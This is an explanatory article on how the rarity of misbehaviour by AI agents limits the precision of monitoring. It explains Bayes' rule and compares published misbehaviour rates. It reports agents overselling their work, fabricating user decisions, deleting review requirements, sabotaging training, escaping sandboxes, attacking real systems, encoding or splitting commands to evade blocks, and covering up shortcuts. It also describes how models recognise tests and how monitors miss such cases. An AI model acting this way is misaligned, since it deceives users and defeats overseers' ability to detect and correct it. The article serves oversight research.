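# How the rate of AI misbehaviour decides which monitoring is worth deploying

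## What counts as a misaligned instance, and how monitoring is scored

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task largely on its own by running commands, editing files and calling other software. A person checks on it occasionally or only at the end. The companies that build agents also use many of them internally. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. People cannot read everything so many agents do, so the companies run monitors. These are automated systems, usually other AI models, that read the record of an agent's work and flag it if it looks suspicious. Human reviewers then examine some of the flagged records.

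The less often agents misbehave, the smaller the share of a monitor's flags that are correct. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones, where a session is the full record of one agent's work on one task. If one session in five is bad, about 96 of every 100 flags are correct. If one in a million is bad, the monitor produces about 11,000 false flags for every correct one. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week, out of roughly 100,000 that the monitors flag. In the one-in-a-million case, reviewers who picked 50 of the example monitor's flags at random each week would find a bad session about once every four years.

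### Misalignment, misuse and error

In monitoring, misaligned behaviour means an agent acting against what its user or developer wants. Mild cases are very ordinary. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 real coding sessions, looked for "overselling", where an agent describes its work to the user more favourably than the evidence in the session supports. In one session, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a decision for each and saved them all in a file as the user's own choices. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* tentatively attributes this kind of behaviour to a general "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency to make the task look as if it went well.

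The Transluce study also counted "monitor evasion", where an agent weakens the checks on its own work without permission. One agent needed a reviewer's approval to merge its code into a main branch. It deleted the requirement, merged the code and put the requirement back. Covert sabotage is more serious still. In an experiment set in an AI laboratory, Anthropic found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a training pipeline zeros in place of the vectors it was supposed to use, let the run appear to succeed, and disclosed the change only when asked directly.

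*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from misuse and mistakes. In misuse, the user deliberately instructs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system did not know that its output would cause harm. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias learned in training and harm that the system makes no attempt to hide. The groups can also overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company.

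Other sources define misalignment differently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety check for the company's coding agent, lists four reasons for a dangerous action: overeagerness (the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve), honest mistakes, hijacking by instructions planted in a file or web page, and a misaligned model. It calls an agent misaligned only if the agent has a goal of its own, which Anthropic's engineers did not see in practice at the time. The agent that removed the review requirement was probably just overeager by that standard. OpenAI's alignment blog instead starts from the effect on users, so it includes problems that the company's written specification for model behaviour covers only loosely and a few that users apparently never noticed. The same set of sessions can therefore have a misalignment rate that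 is close to zero or quite noticeable, depending on the definition used.

The distinction between misalignment and error is the hardest to apply, because it depends on what the model believed. In one of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet while its written reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation. There was clear evidence in the environment that it was real, and the model still attacked when the investigators edited the transcript to make this plainer. They called the actions misaligned. The Transluce study has a more workable rule for its severe cases, which excuses an agent that had some basis for a false belief, such as a misread test summary, but not one that invented a result from nothing. That exemption applies only to the severity rating, so the milder cases in the study's counts probably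 still include some honest errors.

### Instances, sessions and the four outcomes

An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one task or conversation. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are 30,000 instances, not 30,000 models. Each instance produces a session, also called a transcript or trajectory, which contains many completions, or single outputs of the model. Some completions are only text, while others trigger an action, such as running a command or deleting a file.

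A flag is a monitor's signal that a session needs attention. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, and its help page for users, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, both state that a flag does not establish that the agent acted contrary to instructions. In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, human reviewers decide whether flagged activity is concerning and what to do about it.

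Any check of this kind has four possible outcomes. Here they are for the monitor described above, with 100,000 sessions of which one in a thousand is bad:

| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 90 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,089 |
| **No flag** | 10 (false negatives) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 98,911 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

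The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Each of these rates is calculated from a single column of the table. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad. It is calculated from the top row, and here it is 90 of 1,089, or about 8%. If more sessions are bad, the left column grows and the right one shrinks, so precision rises even though the monitor has not changed. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between precision, the two rates and the share of sessions that are bad.

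Developers mostly publish the column figures. When Anthropic first described auto mode, it reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls (single actions, such as a shell command) and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. Because that is only about nine misses, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands invented for the test, a true positive rate of 89%.

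These numbers aren't enough to calculate auto mode's precision. The engineers gathered the dangerous actions separately from the ordinary traffic, so the ratio of 52 to 10,000 reflects how hard they searched and doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. A detection rate on made-up attacks, such as the 1,053 commands, is also informative only if real attacks would look similar, a limitation GovAI raises about tests of offline monitoring.

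The volume of flags limits how high the false positive rate can be. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Even if every flag were wrong, the false positive rate could not be much above 0.2%, which is several times lower than the 1% in the example. We cannot infer from the volume of flags how many bad sessions the monitors miss.

### From actions to sessions

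"One in 10,000" means little until someone says one in 10,000 of what. Suppose that each action has a chance *p* of being bad, independently of the others. The chance that *n* actions in a row are all fine is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that a session of *n* actions contains at least one bad act is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For small values, this is close to *n* times *p*. At a rate of one in 10,000 per action, about 1% of 100-action sessions go wrong.

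| Chance per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 250 (0.4%) | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |

A per-session rate can also be converted to a per-action rate. If a share *P* of sessions with *n* actions each is bad, the chance that any one action is bad is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*), so a rate of 2% over sessions of 100 actions is about one in 5,000 per action.

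False alarms add up in the same way, which is why the bottom row of the table uses auto mode's false positive rate. At that rate, 0.4% per call, a third of harmless sessions with 100 checked calls would contain at least one wrong block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a block, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but sessions with about 26 checked calls would reach 10% from false alarms alone.

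*AgentTracer (2026)*, a paper on tracing hijacked agents, gives a smaller example. Its method compares individual steps with what the user asked for. The researchers ran it on 100 logs that contained no planted attack, and it labelled 38 of 394 steps as misaligned. When they read those 38 steps, they found that 25 did depart from the user's request. The other 13 were errors, out of 369 harmless steps, which is a false positive rate of 3.5%. Each log had only about four harmless steps on average, so if the errors were independent, about 12% of logs would contain at least one. If the researchers had assumed that every step in a log without an attack was harmless, they would have counted all 38 as errors and put the false positive rate at nearly 10%.

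The formula holds only if bad acts are independent, and real misbehaviour comes in clusters. Suppose 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each contain 100 bad acts in total. If the acts are scattered at random, about 100 sessions are bad, which is 1%. If they all fall in one session, the rate is one in 10,000, even though the rate per action is the same. For a given average *p*, the share of bad sessions can lie anywhere between *p* and *n* × *p*, and it falls as the bad acts become more clustered.

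Misaligned instances probably cluster by user and context. In the Transluce study, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. *Conditional misalignment (2026)* found that versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o further trained on data that included insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the prompt had a coding element, such as a code template.

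The Transluce rubrics base each session's score on its worst point, so one bad act is enough to count the session as misaligned, even if the agent later apologises or repairs the damage. That seems a reasonable rule for safety, but it means that longer sessions will have a higher rate of misalignment even if the agent is no more likely to misbehave on any given action.

### Three things called prevalence

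Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of units in which the misbehaviour occurs. Writers on AI risk use the word, or the idea, for at least three different quantities.

One is the share of acts that are bad, counted per action, completion or session. This is what a monitor's flags bear on directly.

Another rate is the share of instances disposed to act badly. It can differ from the share of bad sessions because a disposed instance may never get an opportunity to act badly, and an instance without the disposition can still do so. If a share *d* of instances is disposed, a disposed instance produces a bad session with probability *q*, and any other instance does so with probability *s*, then the share of bad sessions is *dq* + (1 − *d*)*s*. If 1% of instances are disposed, each of those acts badly in one session in a hundred, and the others never do, then one session in 10,000 is bad.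 An observer who sees only that overall rate cannot tell this deployment from one in which every instance has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a bad session.

*d* may also change over time. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that even if a model's motives are largely benign, a few instances could pick up bad goals during real work and pass them on, for example through shared code or memory files. It cites as a precedent the period when xAI's Grok often referred to itself as "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood thinks this route to consistent misalignment is still quite unlikely with current models, because they are not yet good enough at stealth and long-term planning. If it did happen, a value of *d* measured before release would soon be out of date.

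The remaining quantity is the probability that a whole model is misaligned. This is a degree of belief about a single fact, since all copies of a model share the same weights. If 1% of the 30,000 instances, again, are disposed to act badly, there are about 300 to find. If there is a 1% probability that the model itself is misaligned, there are most likely none, but there may be 30,000. The expected number is 300 in both cases, but reviewers can count on finding some by reading enough sessions only in the first case.

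Company risk assessments separate a model's goals from its acts. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, but reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 also distinguishes "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" from "context-dependent misalignment". A model can therefore have some bad sessions even if it is unlikely to be misaligned as a whole. Finding no bad sessions is less reassuring than it seems if a misaligned model would wait for a good moment to act.

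### Before the act, after it, or by chance

Offline review checks the record after the actions have run, so it can limit the damage from a bad action but cannot prevent the action itself. Live blocking checks each action before it runs and stops those that look bad. In a random audit, people read randomly chosen sessions, regardless of the monitor's output.

Companies combine the first two. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how, after its models got out of test environments, the company set up a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs, and also ran monitors over the transcripts of earlier tests. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring is somewhere in between. It works alongside the agent and can stop a conversation, but an action may already have gone through by then. Random audits are harder to find in published accounts. The Transluce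 researchers drew 100 sessions at random while refining their rubrics, but they spot-checked mainly the ones that their AI judge had called severe. A full audit would also have read the others, because those include the sessions a monitor misses, like the ten unflagged bad sessions in the table of outcomes.

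## How often AI agents have been found misbehaving

Published rates of misbehaviour by AI agents range from about 80% of test runs to less than one in a million transcripts. The highest rates come from tests that researchers built to provoke misbehaviour, the lowest from monitoring of everyday work inside AI companies, and those from real coding sessions fall in between.

### Staged tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models, including Mythos 5, broke into real third-party systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) tested models in a simulated exercise that they could solve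 only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

A replica like this measures how a model behaves in a difficult situation that rarely arises in ordinary work. If a share *o* of sessions presents such a situation, and the model misbehaves in a share *r* of those, the situation adds *o* × *r* to the share of sessions with misbehaviour. For example, if one session in 100,000 resembled the replica, a misbehaviour rate of 80% would produce eight such sessions in a million.

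Repeated runs correct for luck. In one real incident, an internal research model realised that its target was real and stopped the attack. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in that transcript, it kept attacking in most runs.

Another staged test gives a lower figure for Mythos 5. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else, and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Kovacs (2026) also reports the improvement in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. The improvement matters beyond the small group of customers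 with access to Mythos, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the generally available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with extra safeguards against misuse.

Mythos 5 therefore has a rate of 80% in one test and 39% in another, and neither figure is the model's overall rate. Comparisons between models are safer within a single test, and Mythos 5 did much worse than the newer models in both tests.

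### Ordinary coding sessions

The best public evidence on everyday use is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which Transluce published in August 2026. Most of its sessions come from *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding sessions gathered automatically from open-source developers' public repositories, and the rest come from Transluce's own work.

Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions (about 95) and severe overselling by the agent of its work in 1.8% of 4,788 (about 86). "Severe" means that the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. With milder cases included, the rates rise to 14.7% for evasion and 34.7% for overselling.

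Claude Fable drafted a rubric for each behaviour from a description and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers rewrote it where necessary. Claude Opus 5 then judged whether the behaviour was present in each transcript, whether that judgement was borderline, and whether the case was severe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the severe cases, and had to write the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

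This procedure is much better at preventing false accusations than at preventing missed cases. The second reader could remove cases from the severe count but not add any, and sessions the judge had cleared did not get a similar check. The rubrics also told the judge to treat unclear severity as not severe. The 1.9% and 1.8% are therefore probably underestimates of severe cases as Transluce defines them. The larger totals are less certain in both directions because the second reader did not check the milder cases.

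Some problems remain even with a careful judge. Lies by omission are hard to spot because the judge has to check the whole transcript to confirm that the agent left something out. Without the full codebase, the judge often can't assess how much a skipped test mattered. Some users may also have been happy with what the agent did. In one session, an agent repeatedly overrode a branch's protection and merged its code, and the user simply asked for more changes.

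One user accounts for almost half of the severe evasion cases. Without that user's 41 cases, the average rate would fall from 1.9% to a little over 1%. But many sessions have no review process for an agent to evade, so the rate among sessions that do have one must be higher than 1.9%.

Misbehaviour was much rarer in Transluce's own sessions. The same judge found severe evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions (at most one case, given rounding) and severe overselling in 0.1% of 3,627. Including milder cases, the rates were 0.7% for evasion and 5.7% for overselling. Evasion of any severity was about 20 times as common in SWE-chat as at Transluce. The study's data can't separate the effects of the users, tasks, project rules and models on this difference. Within SWE-chat, overselling rates ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but those two figures are based on only 46 and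 37 sessions, and developers gave different models different work. A company that used the SWE-chat rate as an estimate for its own agents could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Training

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and receives a score for each, so developers have plenty of behaviour to examine before anyone uses the model. For Anthropic's *System Card* on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), researchers sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across training. A tool built on Claude Opus 4.6 summarised each transcript and rated the summary for surprising or concerning behaviour.

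The model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. When it succeeded, it downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. A broader category of behaviour, gaining extra access inside its environment after something blocked it, appeared in about 0.2% of episodes. Examples include reaching a command line from a restricted graphical interface and recovering information that the task had deliberately hidden. The model sometimes did this even when told not to.

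It's hard to say whether the rate of misbehaviour in training overstates or understates the rate afterwards. Training tasks reward success and sometimes leave a shortcut open, which should push the rate up, and the sample includes unfinished versions of the model. But the tool rated summaries, so it could miss anything a summary left out.

### Internal use

Anthropic's staff also used Mythos Preview for real work before its release, with an offline monitor checking the sessions. Anthropic reports attempts to circumvent restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. It gives the same upper limit for a related behaviour, starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. Many bypasses happened when the model lacked access it needed or when something had broken. For instance, during an outage of a classifier that approves commands, the model sometimes encoded its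 commands to get around the block. Such cases probably cluster, since one outage can affect many sessions at once.

Clear dishonesty was much rarer, occurring in fewer than two in a million completions. When asked to look for security flaws, earlier versions of the model occasionally inserted flaws into a sandboxed copy of the software and presented them as discoveries. Cover-ups were rarer still. In one, the model used a prohibited method to get the exact answer to an estimation question, and reasoned that its submission shouldn't be too accurate. The monitor found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none from the final version of the model. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in settings where there is more to cover up.

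These small percentages still added up to a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions.

In the newer system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again reports circumvention attempts and similar acts in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, comparable to Mythos 5. In September 2026, Anthropic gave the same upper bound for Mythos 5.1. An upper bound can hide a trend, since the published figure would stay the same if the true rate fell from 0.009% to 0.001%.

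In the replica of the cybersecurity incident, Mythos 5 was more than twice as likely as Opus 5 to do harm, yet the two models have been found misbehaving at similar rates in internal use. Internal work may almost never create the situation in which they differ, or the monitor may miss the cases where they do. Either way, the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary deployment is weak evidence about how a model behaves under unusual pressure.

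OpenAI has monitored its internal coding agents on an even larger scale. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the company's monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, had checked tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert. No real conversation reached the highest level, for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden goal.

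If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 to 90,000 conversations. The true rate of moderate misbehaviour could be well below this, because many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff tried to provoke the agents. It could also be higher if the monitor missed many cases. One alert concerned an agent that ran into an "Access is denied" error and split a suspicious payload into small steps so that none of them looked bad. OpenAI found that its own prompt had encouraged this, and rewording the prompt made similar incidents less frequent, so the rate depends on the company's instructions as well as on the model.

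### Why the figures do not fit on one scale

| Rate | Unit | Behaviour | Setting and method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 80% (Mythos 5), 30% (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1) | Runs | Severely harmful action | Replica of a real incident | September 2026 |
| 39% (Mythos 5), 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) | Scenarios | Use of outside credentials or files | Weakened sandbox | November 2026 |
| 34.7%, of which 1.8% severe | Sessions | Overselling | SWE-chat, AI judge | August 2026 |
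| 14.7%, of which 1.9% severe | Sessions | Monitor evasion | SWE-chat, AI judge | August 2026 |
| 0.2% | Training episodes | Gaining extra access when blocked | Mythos Preview, AI-written summaries | April 2026 |
| 0.05% | Training episodes | Attempts to get round network restrictions | Mythos Preview, AI-written summaries | April 2026 |
| Under 0.01% | Completions | Bypassing restrictions | Anthropic's internal use, monitor | April to September 2026 |
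| Roughly 0.001% to 0.005% | Conversations | Moderate alerts, including red-teaming | OpenAI's internal use, monitor | March 2026 |
| Under 0.0002% | Completions | Clear dishonesty | Anthropic's internal use, monitor | April 2026 |
| Under 0.0001% | Transcripts | Clear cover-ups | Anthropic's internal use, monitor | April 2026 |

The reported rates differ partly because they use different units. The 1.9% for severe evasion is at least 190 times Anthropic's ceiling of 0.01% for bypassed restrictions, but the first is a share of sessions and the second a share of completions. *SWE-chat* describes a dataset of 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or about 59 calls per session. If bad acts were independent, a rate of 1.9% per session would correspond to about one bad act in 3,000 calls, which is only about three times Anthropic's ceiling of one in 10,000. The 14.7% rate that includes milder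 cases would correspond to one in 370 calls, or 27 times the ceiling. This conversion is rough, since a completion is not exactly a tool call and the evasion cases cluster by user, but the difference in units still accounts for much of the gap.

The choice of denominator can matter more than the unit. The four cybersecurity incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic's first search found six of them in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests where the model might have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. After finding the seventh, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million. But in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to attack a real company, so only the first rate is a useful guide to how often this happens in cybersecurity tests.

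Severity labels also differ between organisations. Transluce classes an agent merging unreviewed code into production as severe, but OpenAI would rate this far below its highest level if the agent was only trying to finish its task. The Claude models that broke into real systems were still pursuing their assigned exercise, so even they might not count as schemers.

Rates that come from a monitor also leave out whatever the monitor missed. If the monitor's recall is *t*, and reviewers correctly confirm each bad session that it flags, then

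true rate = confirmed rate ÷ *t*.

At *t* = 50% the true rate is twice the published one, and at *t* = 5% it is 20 times as high. Nobody knows *t* for real traffic, and Tarre reports that OpenAI cannot yet measure it with confidence. OpenAI's monitor did flag every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees mostly report what is easy to notice. Less than 0.1% of the company's internal traffic also goes unmonitored, mainly in unusual or local set-ups, but out of tens of millions of sessions that could still be tens of thousands.

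A monitor may also miss the worst cases more often than the mild ones. When Anthropic tested newer offline monitors on its three main incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack, which worried the company most, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. The company had earlier observed that the bypass attempts it detected in Mythos Preview were never subtle. The model may have made no subtle attempts, or the monitoring may have been able to catch only clumsy ones.

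### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a staged test if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The model may mention it in its output or reasoning, or it may appear only in the model's internal activity, which researchers can partly read with interpretability tools. Using such tools, Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

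For later models, Anthropic counted the transcripts in which a model's awareness of being tested was connected to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the shares as 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). This figure is compatible with the 43% because a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought.

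Some simple algebra gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share *a* of runs, misbehaves at rate *r*₁ in those runs, and misbehaves at rate *r*₂ in the others. The measured rate is

*m* = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₂.

In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, so *r*₁ is zero and *r*₂ = *m* ÷ (1 − *a*). Mythos 5.2 scored 3.1% in the weakened sandbox. If *a* were 43%, its rate in runs where it suspects nothing would be at most 5.4%, but if *a* were 96%, the rate could be as high as 78%. These awareness figures come from other tests, so neither result is an estimate for the sandbox, but they show that a low score is weak evidence of good behaviour if the model nearly always suspects a test and nobody knows how the suspicion affects it.

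A model may also be more willing to attack when it thinks nobody can get hurt. In the replica of the cybersecurity incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. The 30% rate may therefore overstate the danger, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. But Mythos 5 also called its environment a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so a model's statement that it is in a simulation is not very reassuring.

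Researchers can directly measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with that recognition and comparing misbehaviour rates with and without it. Anthropic included an audit of this kind in its checks before the internal release of Mythos Preview. For Mythos 5.2, though, cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Until such estimates are routine, the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test is good evidence of better behaviour in tests, but somewhat weaker evidence of better behaviour in real work.

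Real sessions largely avoid this problem, and they also contain situations that test designers didn't think of. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours of alignment testing before allowing general internal use. The tests missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only once staff were using the model. The company's automated auditor cannot easily simulate very long sessions, and detecting rare behaviours takes many transcripts.

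OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience with a model built to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when a sandbox stopped them from posting results to a public GitHub repository. The new model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the results, although its instructions were to share them only on Slack. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sessions and new tests based on the failures, and then restored limited use. By July 2026 the company had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks. It published no rate of misbehaviour for the new model, and the March figures are a poor guide because they predate it.

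## How the rate of misbehaviour sets the precision of a flag

The precision of a monitor's flags depends on its true positive rate (TPR), its false positive rate (FPR) and the prevalence *p*, which here means the share of sessions that are bad. Out of *N* sessions, *pN* are bad, and the monitor flags TPR × *pN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* sessions are harmless, and it flags FPR × (1 − *p*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags, *N* cancels, which leaves

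precision = (TPR × *p*) ÷ (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)).

This is Bayes' rule applied to flags. It has a simpler form in terms of odds, the ratio of bad sessions to harmless ones, which start at *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

odds after a flag = odds before × (TPR ÷ FPR).

Statisticians call TPR ÷ FPR the likelihood ratio. The monitor from the earlier examples flags 90% of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 90. A flag from it multiplies the odds that a session is bad by 90, whether misbehaviour is common or rare. If one session in five is bad, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 22.5 to 1. If one in a million is bad, they rise from about 1 to a million to only about 1 to 11,000.

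| Bad sessions | Precision at 1% FPR | False flags per correct flag at 1% FPR | FPR needed for half the flags to be right | FPR needed for nine in ten to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% | 0.04 | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 1.1 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 111 | 0.009% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 11,111 | 0.00009% | 0.00001% |

All of these figures assume a TPR of 90%. A better TPR would barely change them, since catching every bad session would raise the likelihood ratio only from 90 to 100. Cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would raise the ratio to 900. At one bad session in 10,000, perfect detection would raise precision from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the FPR instead would raise it to 8.3%.

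Calculating an upper limit on precision requires neither error rate. Correct flags can't outnumber bad sessions, so precision is at most *p* divided by the share of sessions the monitor flags. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. If one transcript in 10,000 is bad, at most 5% to 10% of those flags are right, however good the monitors are.

### How low the false positive rate has to be

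To find the FPR that gives a chosen precision *q*, rearrange the formula:

FPR = TPR × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − *q*) ÷ *q*).

For half the flags to be right, the last factor is 1, so when misbehaviour is rare the FPR has to be about TPR × *p*. The monitor can wrongly flag harmless sessions only about as often as bad sessions occur. For nine flags in ten to be right, the FPR has to be a ninth of that.

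Showing that a monitor is this good takes a lot of data. If a monitor raises no false flags on *n* harmless sessions, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To support the 0.009% in the table, a developer would need about 33,000 harmless sessions with no false flags, and the one-in-a-million case would require more than three million. A monitor that raises no false flags on a few hundred harmless sessions could therefore still have almost any precision when misbehaviour is rare.

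### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Intrusion detection systems read a network's logs and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that false alarms limit such systems more than missed attacks do, and extended the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is.

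Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed it had 1,000,000 log records and one or two attempted intrusions a day. He estimated from an earlier study of attack traces in logs that an average intrusion affects 10 records. Two intrusions a day would then account for 20 of the million records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, has to respond to the alarms.

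Suppose the system detects every attack and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 events. It raises about one false alarm a day alongside two correct ones, so about 66% of alarms are right. If it detects only 70% of attacks, that figure falls only to about 58%. But at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and at most two correct ones, so about 2% of alarms are right even if it detects every attack. Axelsson thought the officer would soon learn to ignore such a system, even though it is right about 99.9% of harmless events.

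Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate had to be below about 1 in 100,000 per event. This agrees with the formula, since a 70% detection rate and a base rate of 2 in 100,000 require a false alarm rate of 1.4 in 100,000 for half the alarms to be right. The 50% standard is the least supported part of the argument, because Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied on research in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that operators would lose faith in the alarms even before half of them were false.

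By contrast, nearly every event that raises no alarm is harmless, whatever the detection rate, because attacks are so rare. This is little evidence that the system works, since nearly all events are harmless to begin with.

Axelsson then compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false alarm rates between 10 and 1,000 times too high, and he estimated that between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of their alarms would be correct. Detectors that look for anything unusual did worst. Some of the others came close to the required performance, including a detector that used signatures of known attacks and did best in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. But detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. Axelsson also suspected that the tests understated false alarms, because the harmless traffic varied too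 little between training and testing.

He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log records without a matching increase in attacks. The same could happen with AI agents if companies run more of them and each misbehaves less often. OpenAI's moderate-severity alerts already occur once in every 20,000 to 90,000 conversations, a range that includes his assumed base rate of one in 50,000.

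### Where the argument fails

Axelsson's calculation uses fixed error rates, but real ones depend on the traffic. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for agents following instructions an attacker has planted in their data. One detector, a simple statistical model of which tools an agent calls and how, flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are harder to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, replacing all the ordinary harmless sessions with hard negatives would cut the detector's precision from 11.7% to 3.9%.

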